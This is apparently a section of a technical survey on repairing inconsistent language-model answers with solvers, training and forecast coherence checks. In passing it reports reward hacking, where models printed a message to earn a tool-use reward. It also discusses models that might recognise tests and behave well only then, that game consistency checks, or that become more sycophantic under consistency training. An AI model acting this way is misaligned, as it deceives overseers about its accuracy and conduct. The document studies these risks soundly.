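In *SAT-RL*, Sun and Meel (2026) trained models to write a program for a solver and read the result. They rewarded both the final answer and the translation, using a solver to check whether the model's formula was logically equivalent to the correct one. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, rose from 14.1% to 97.2% on logic puzzles of the kind used in training. Its starting score was low in large part because answers were in the wrong format. A version trained to use tools without the solver-based rewards reached 83.5%.

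The trained model's formulas were equivalent to the correct ones 94.0% of the time. When Sun and Meel left out the reward for equivalence, the rate fell to 80.6%, and some attempts contained programs that only imported the solver and printed a message, which was enough to earn the reward for using a tool. Training can reduce the translation errors that weaken the other guarantees, but rewarding equivalence requires correct formulas to compare with.

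On 1,901 puzzles from another collection, accuracy rose from 33.9% to 59.9%. The collection isn't entirely new to the model, since 180 of the puzzles are sudokus and magic squares, both of which appeared in an earlier stage of training. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 72.5% without this training. The training took about 24 hours on eight graphics processors.

*Rewarding Novel Deductions* (Ali, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the solver only during training. Its method, SPRING, has the model write each reasoning step in words and as a formula. SPRING rewards a step if it follows from the puzzle's premises but not from the earlier steps alone, so repeating an earlier step earns no reward. It penalizes contradictory steps.

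The table shows the percentage of puzzles or questions that Qwen3-4B-Thinking got right. The middle column gives the better of two versions trained with rewards only for readable and correct answers.

| Test | Before training | Answer rewards only | SPRING |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZebraLogic | 24.0 | 67.3 | 73.7 |
| AR-LSAT | 7.7 | 66.5 | 72.2 |
| Knights and Knaves | 55.3 | 76.6 | 88.7 |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary reinforcement learning, and the solver's step-by-step rewards added 6 to 12 points. These rewards also made the reasoning more consistent. In failed ZebraLogic attempts, the model made 0.46 contradictions per 100 steps, compared with 6.77 when Ali and colleagues removed the reward for new deductions. Training took up to about 19 hours on four graphics processors. The researchers trained and tested the model on the same kinds of puzzle, so these results don't show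 whether the benefit extends to unfamiliar rules.

#### When training pays for itself

LoCo-LMs took about a tenth of a second less per question than ConCoRD, so on the same hardware each hour of training would take roughly 36,000 questions to recover. This estimate excludes the work of preparing facts and rules. A new base model or a changed policy also requires retraining, whereas a solver can use a revised rule immediately.

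Training also changes only how likely a model is to be consistent. LoCo-LMs and SPRING have no check that stops a contradictory answer from reaching the user. SAT-RL keeps the solver. The solver's result is correct for the formula it receives, but the formula may be wrong and the model may misreport the result.

### The methods side by side

The costs in the table are for n questions, except in the row for deletion.

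| Method | Guarantee | Cost | Added delay | Main failure | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection, hard constraints | Satisfies all listed constraints, if some combination of candidates does | n(n − 1)J² NLI comparisons, or a ready-made rule list | Short | A false constraint forces a wrong answer | Answer probabilities, to choose between valid sets |
| Selection, soft constraints | Lowest total penalty, if solved exactly | Same | Short | Misplaced confidence flips a correct answer | Answer probabilities |
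| Deletion with a language model as judge | Consistent if the judge is right | Roughly 40 calls for 30 claims with four conflicts | Long | Missed conflicts remain | Text only |
| Rules in the prompt | None | Longer prompts | Usually short | The model ignores or misapplies a rule | Text only |
| Regeneration with a solver check and "unknown" | Satisfiable record; consistent answers if the translation is right | About 2.3n calls in Salla and colleagues' test | About half as long again | Wrong or missing commitments | Text only |
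| Training without a solver at answer time | None | Training run, facts and rules | None | Unfamiliar types of rule | Parameters |
| Training to use a solver | Correct result for the formula written | Training run, then solver calls | Depends on the number of calls | Wrong formula | Parameters |

Some providers don't reveal answer probabilities. A system can estimate them by sampling each answer several times, but selection then costs about as much as voting.

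### Combining the repairs

The step that carries the guarantee has to come last, because any rewriting after it can introduce a new conflict. Among the earlier steps, it makes sense to start with those that prevent conflicts or resolve them cheaply:

1. Add the relevant rules to the prompt, along with earlier answers that have passed a check.
2. Generate one or more candidate answers to each question.
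3. Use a solver to look for a combination that satisfies the hard constraints.
4. If there is none, send the conflict to the model and ask for new answers.
5. Check the answers that the user will see against the record, and replace any that still conflict with "unknown".

The full sequence appears to be untested, and BeliefBank's results suggest that the combined gain will be smaller than the sum of the separate gains. Adding earlier answers to the prompt raised F1 by about 10 points on its own but by less than one point when the solver also ran.

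Selecting before regenerating saves model calls, but the solver may resolve a conflict by flipping a less confident answer that was right, without the model rereading the source. A system could therefore select only when one combination has a clearly lower penalty than the others and regenerate when the penalties are close. In the sparrow example, the penalty was 0.6 for flipping "no feet" and 0.8 for breaking the rule, which is close enough to justify regenerating.

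Salla and colleagues describe another combination, voting with a solver. The system samples several answers to each question, discards those that conflict with the record, and takes a vote among the rest. Suppose the question is whether sparrows have feet, and the record already contains "a sparrow is a bird" and a hard rule that birds have feet. If 14 of 20 samples are "no", the filter removes them and the system returns "yes" based on the other six. If all 20 were "no", the system would need a fallback.

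This method requires 20 answers, 20 extractions and up to 20 solver checks per question, and Salla and colleagues give no results for it. It also gives earlier answers priority over later ones. If the record wrongly contained "a sparrow has no feet", the filter would remove every sample that correctly identified the sparrow as a bird. Letting the system withdraw earlier answers would help, as it does in their main repair loop.

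Training comes before all these steps, and Calanzone and colleagues note that LoCo-LMs can also work with a solver. Training would then reduce the number of repairs needed. If it cut the share of conflicting answers from 18% to 5% and repairs still succeeded a third of the time, the expected number of repair attempts per question would fall from 0.3 to about 0.08. The extraction and solver check would still have to run on every answer.

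## Whether consistent answers are more accurate and more trustworthy

If two answers contradict each other, at least one is false. More generally, if every constraint is true, the number of false answers in a set is at least the smallest number a system must change to make the set consistent. A program can compute this minimum without knowing the correct answers, which is a good reason to expect that repairing inconsistencies will also improve accuracy.

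To remove an error, though, the system has to pick the false answer. Suppose a model answers that a sparrow is a bird, with confidence 0.9, and that it has no feet, with confidence 0.6. Suppose also that the confidences are accurate, the errors are independent and every bird has feet. The two answers can't both be right, so three cases remain:

| "Is a bird" | "Has no feet" | Weight | Probability, given the conflict |
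|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 | 78% |
| Wrong | Right | 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 | 13% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 | 9% |

Taken alone, the answer "has no feet" has a 40% chance of being wrong. The conflict raises this to 87%, so flipping the answer would probably correct it.

Now suppose the model reports the same confidences but is right 60% of the time about birds and 90% of the time about feet. "Has no feet" is then wrong in only 22% of such conflicts. The solver still flips it every time, so in the other 78% of conflicts it replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. The answers end up equally consistent whether the flip was right or wrong. Repair also leaves false answers in place when they agree with one another, because no conflict triggers it.

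### Where repair has improved accuracy

Consistency rose sharply in all three experiments below, but accuracy did not always rise. The figures are percentages, and BeliefBank's accuracy is its F1 score.

| System and test | Consistency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BeliefBank, solver alone | 72.5 → 96.0 | 69.3 → 85.8 |
| REFLEX, EntailmentBank | 87.0 → 96.1 | 79.4 → 79.9 |
| REFLEX, OBQA | 88.2 → 95.9 | 74.0 → 75.0 |
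| REFLEX, QuaRTz | 85.7 → 96.6 | 80.2 → 80.0 |
| Multi-query repair loop, DeepSeek-R1 | 56 → 94 | 80 → 85 |

Even the five-point gain in the last row may have little to do with repair. Salla and colleagues came within a point of that gain with step-by-step prompting, which doesn't compare answers.

BeliefBank had more errors to correct than REFLEX, and many were easy to catch because they broke rules about mutually exclusive categories. The model behind REFLEX answered 74% to 80% of the questions correctly before repair, so repair could turn more correct answers into wrong ones. Kassner and colleagues scored REFLEX on one answer per question, but the solver could change any of about 350 statements, so many corrections may have improved the explanation without affecting the score.

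REFLEX also lacked BeliefBank's hand-collected rules and relied on rules the model generated, so one misconception could affect an answer, the statements supporting it and the rule connecting them.

Errors shared across statements weaken the evidence that a repair depends on, so generating more statements won't help if they all rest on the same misconception. Shared errors also limit the benefit of translating a statement several times.

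*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) examined errors that a model repeats every time it samples an answer to the same question. As models grew, these errors stayed as common or became more common, while other errors became rarer. All four types of detector tested detected the repeated errors poorly. But different models often repeated different errors, and a detector that also used a second model's internal states did much better. A repair system may likewise benefit from a judge or NLI model that doesn't share the answering model's mistakes.

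### Checking forecasts before the outcome is known

A program can check whether a forecast for 2028 fits with related forecasts before anyone can grade it. Repairing inconsistent forecasts also has a firmer basis than repairing inconsistent yes-or-no answers. *Probability Contracts* (2026) cites a 2009 result by Predd and colleagues as the classical justification for coherent forecasts, meaning forecasts that obey the laws of probability. For any incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set gets a better total score whatever happens.

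Suppose a model gives a candidate a 50% chance of winning and a 70% chance of not winning. Lowering both forecasts by ten points makes them add up to 100%:

| Outcome | Squared error before | Squared error after |
|---|---|---|
| The candidate wins | 0.25 + 0.49 = 0.74 | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |
| The candidate loses | 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34 | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 |

The gain is certain but small, and it applies only to the total. If the candidate wins, the first forecast has moved the wrong way, from 50% to 40%.

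This fits the small improvement in accuracy that Yuan and colleagues got from projecting GPT-5.1's forecasts onto the closest coherent set.

#### Consistency as a sign of accuracy

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes testing the consistency of systems whose answers people can't grade. One such system is Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any human. Rotating or mirroring certain positions doesn't change who should win, but it sometimes changed the program's estimate of a player's winning chances by as much as 69%. Large discrepancies were very rare, but they show that a system that is excellent overall can still contradict itself badly.

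GPT-4's forecasts were much less consistent. In 59% of cases they strongly violated Bayes' rule, which links the probability of A given B to the probability of B given A.

To find out whether more consistent models also forecast better, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measured each violation by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the model. If the model gives probability p to an event and q to its negation, then

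guaranteed profit = −2 ln[√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)].

The formula assumes a market with logarithmic payouts. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 give a profit of about 0.01, and probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 give about 0.06, although both totals differ from 1 by 0.1. Mistakes near 0 and 1 give a larger profit because probabilities in those ranges express near-certainty.

Paleka and colleagues tested eight models from 2024, with and without step-by-step reasoning, on ten kinds of check. The next table gives the correlation between the size of the violations and the Brier score. A positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

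| Check | Prediction-market questions | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| P(A and B) is compatible with P(A) and P(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| P(A or B) is compatible with P(A) and P(B) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check in the first row was the best guide, perhaps partly because it is harder to pass by accident. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes the negation check but fails the conditional one, because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5.

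These correlations are across forecasters, and stronger models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Error rates on a general knowledge exam also correlated with the Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38. The table therefore supports using consistency to compare models, but it doesn't show that making one model more consistent will make it more accurate.

#### Repairing one kind of violation

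Paleka and colleagues tested that question separately with GPT-4o mini. Their program asks the model a question along with logically related ones, computes the coherent probabilities that a trader would use to exploit inconsistencies in the answers, and returns the adjusted forecast for the original question. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks the program used, and repairing negation and paraphrase together improved consistency on both. Neither accuracy nor consistency on other checks reliably improved. This may be partly because the program returns only one forecast from each adjusted set, while the mathematical guarantee covers the set's total score.

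Fluri and colleagues had seen a similar pattern when they prompted GPT-4 to work out the opposite question and answer both together. The table shows the percentage of strong violations.

| Prompt | Negation | Paraphrase | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.9 | 12.5 | 58.8 |
| Answer the opposite question too | 2.9 | 17.3 | 68.6 |

Paraphrase violations also rose with GPT-3.5, from 30.8% to 41.3%. The change on Bayes' rule may be due to chance, since it amounts to five of 51 sets of questions and GPT-3.5 moved in the other direction.

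Training for accuracy doesn't fix every kind of violation either. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), reinforcement learning on forecasting questions reduced a small model's violations, measured by guaranteed profit, by 15% overall. Violations of the check on "A and B" fell by 75%, but violations of the negation check got worse.

*Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes a training penalty for incoherence in general, instead of separate penalties for failing a few specific checks. A general measure matters because simple checks can miss a lot of incoherence. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) tested forecasts about stock returns and found more incoherence when the events had richer logical relations. Adding irrelevant details to the prompt could increase incoherence tenfold.

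### Contradictions that a repair should not erase

#### Sources that disagree

A repair that deletes as few claims as possible tends to favour whatever most sources repeat. Suppose three news reports put the start of an outage at 9:00 because they all copied the same press release, while an engineer's log puts it at 8:00. The system removes the log entry because that takes one deletion, while removing the reports would take three. He et al. warn that consistency isn't truth and that automatic deletion may suppress valid or minority evidence. They add that sources may legitimately disagree or differ only in how specific they are.

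Recording who made each claim removes the logical conflict. "The press release gives 9:00" and "the log gives 8:00" are both true, and a reader can judge which source is more reliable. If the report needs a single starting time, someone still has to choose one, but the reader can see that the sources differ.

Some apparent conflicts come from ambiguous wording. In about 10% of the REFLEX errors that Kassner and colleagues examined, a statement had more than one reasonable reading. For a question about which type of reservoir could always provide freshwater, the expected answer was mountain glaciers. The model assigned high confidence to the statement that glaciers won't always be there, so the solver rejected that answer to keep the statements consistent.

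#### Statements that an explanation reconciles

"Cassie hates coffee" and "She buys coffee every day" seem incompatible, but both can be true if Cassie fetches coffee for her colleagues. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2026), in *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs*, tested whether models can generate such explanations. They started from 275 sentence pairs, each labeled by 100 people. "Contradiction" was the most common label for every pair, but on average only 62% of people chose it, and they were never unanimous. A detector that flags these pairs would send them for repair even though people disagree about whether they are contradictory.

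The models had to reconcile the 195 sentence pairs that a language-model judge also considered contradictory. An explanation succeeded if it was compatible with the first sentence and the two together implied the second. This test is stricter than reconciliation requires, because an explanation can make the second sentence possible without implying it. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest success rate of the 13 models, at 62.6%. Longer reasoning was associated with failure, with 44% lower odds of success for each doubling of output length, after adjusting for the model and for how many people saw a contradiction.

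An explanation can pass this test and still be false, because the test doesn't check whether Cassie really buys coffee for anyone. A repair system that added such explanations to its answers would be inventing facts to make those answers consistent. It could instead ask the user or search the source for confirmation before deleting either statement.

#### Moral answers from different schools of thought

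A model should be able to report disagreements in moral philosophy. Deontology judges actions by rules, so it may forbid a lie even when the truth does harm. Utilitarianism judges actions by their results, so it may permit the same lie. If a record contains both "this lie is forbidden" and "this lie is permitted", a solver will find a contradiction unless each entry names the school it comes from.

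Contradictions within one school of thought are better candidates for repair. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) asked three small open models to answer three related questions about each scenario from the standpoint of a single school. They translated the answers into formulas about what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden, and compared them in pairs. The share of contradictory pairs ranged from almost none to 78%, depending on the school and the scenario. The three questions framed the moral tension slightly differently, so some of the differences may be justified. Language models also did part of the translation, which could have added or hidden contradictions.

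### What happens to trust when conflicts disappear

A user who sees two contradictory answers knows to check them. If a system repairs the answers silently, the user loses that warning, but the model is unchanged. The model may give the same false answer in another conversation, where no related question exposes the error.

Contradictions can't warn someone who asks only one question, because that person never sees them. Nokhiz and colleagues cite an experiment in which ChatGPT's inconsistent advice on moral dilemmas shifted people's judgments, and the participants underestimated its influence. An overseer who compares many conversations can notice contradictions more easily, but only if they can see the answers from before the repair.

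After repair, only 6% of DeepSeek-R1's bundles in Salla and colleagues' main test still contained a contradiction. That figure measures the whole system, including the repair, so an operator who tracked nothing else might not notice if a new version of the model contradicted itself twice as often. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model could also learn during training to do well on consistency checks without becoming more accurate, which would make the checks a weaker measure of its accuracy. Even without such training, as Fluri and colleagues point out, passing simple checks is not enough to justify absolute trust.

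#### The case for training models to be consistent

Pres and colleagues argue in their position paper that developers should optimise for consistency anyway. Standard training scores each answer separately, so it can't directly express a requirement such as giving the same factual answer to users with different opinions. One of their proposals adds a term for groups of related answers:

training score = usual score + λ × average consistency score.

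A consistent group scores 0, an inconsistent one scores −1, and λ sets how much this matters.

A model could raise its consistency score by giving vague answers that never conflict. Pres and colleagues reply that training should also reward helpful and specific answers, or keep the model close to its original behaviour. They leave open how much accuracy or flexibility a model might lose, but argue that in high-stakes work, some loss of accuracy could be acceptable if the model consistently explains its own behaviour.

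Another objection is that someone still has to specify which answers should agree. They respond that judging whether answers are consistent is much easier than producing consistent ones. That is plausible for two short answers but less so for larger sets, since GPT-4o missed many conflicts among its own answers in the test by Song and colleagues.

The most serious objection is that strong pressure to be consistent might lead a model to develop a stable representation of itself, which could help it recognise when developers are testing it and behave well only then. Pres and colleagues answer that consistent models should be easier to oversee, because deception is harder to keep up across many related checks. They give no experimental evidence for this, and they still want separate tests for deception.

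Evidence on safety is mixed. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, deliberately gave models bad habits and then trained them for consistency. The training reduced some habits, such as exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, but strengthened others, especially sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A habit that a model shows in every version of a question is already consistent, so consistency training can reinforce it. Because the habits were artificial, the effect on ordinary models may differ.

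Pres and colleagues don't call for perfect consistency, and they acknowledge the result on sycophancy. They argue mainly for changing how models behave, so their argument gives little support to a system that leaves the model unchanged and hides its contradictions.

#### Logging conflicts and showing revisions

A system can repair contradictory answers without losing the warning they provide if it logs the original answers, the minimal conflict set, the constraint involved and the change it made. QXR can already return the conflicts it finds along with the repaired set. Developers could use such a log to track how often the model contradicts itself before repair, and on which subjects it does so most. A constraint that keeps appearing in the log may itself be wrong.

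Users need less detail, but they should be told when a repair changes an answer they have already seen. If a scheduling assistant told someone that Bob was free on Tuesday and later withdraws this, the notice should include the old answer and the reason for the change. When two repairs have nearly equal penalties, the system could show both, because the choice between them is nearly arbitrary. Reporting every small correction would probably lead people to ignore the notices, especially if the detector raises many false alarms.

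Explanations of a repair may also lead users to trust answers more than they should. REFLEX gave a consistent set of supporting reasons for every answer, yet about one in four or five answers was still wrong. Kassner and colleagues expected its networks of statements to help users decide when to trust an answer, but did not run a user study.
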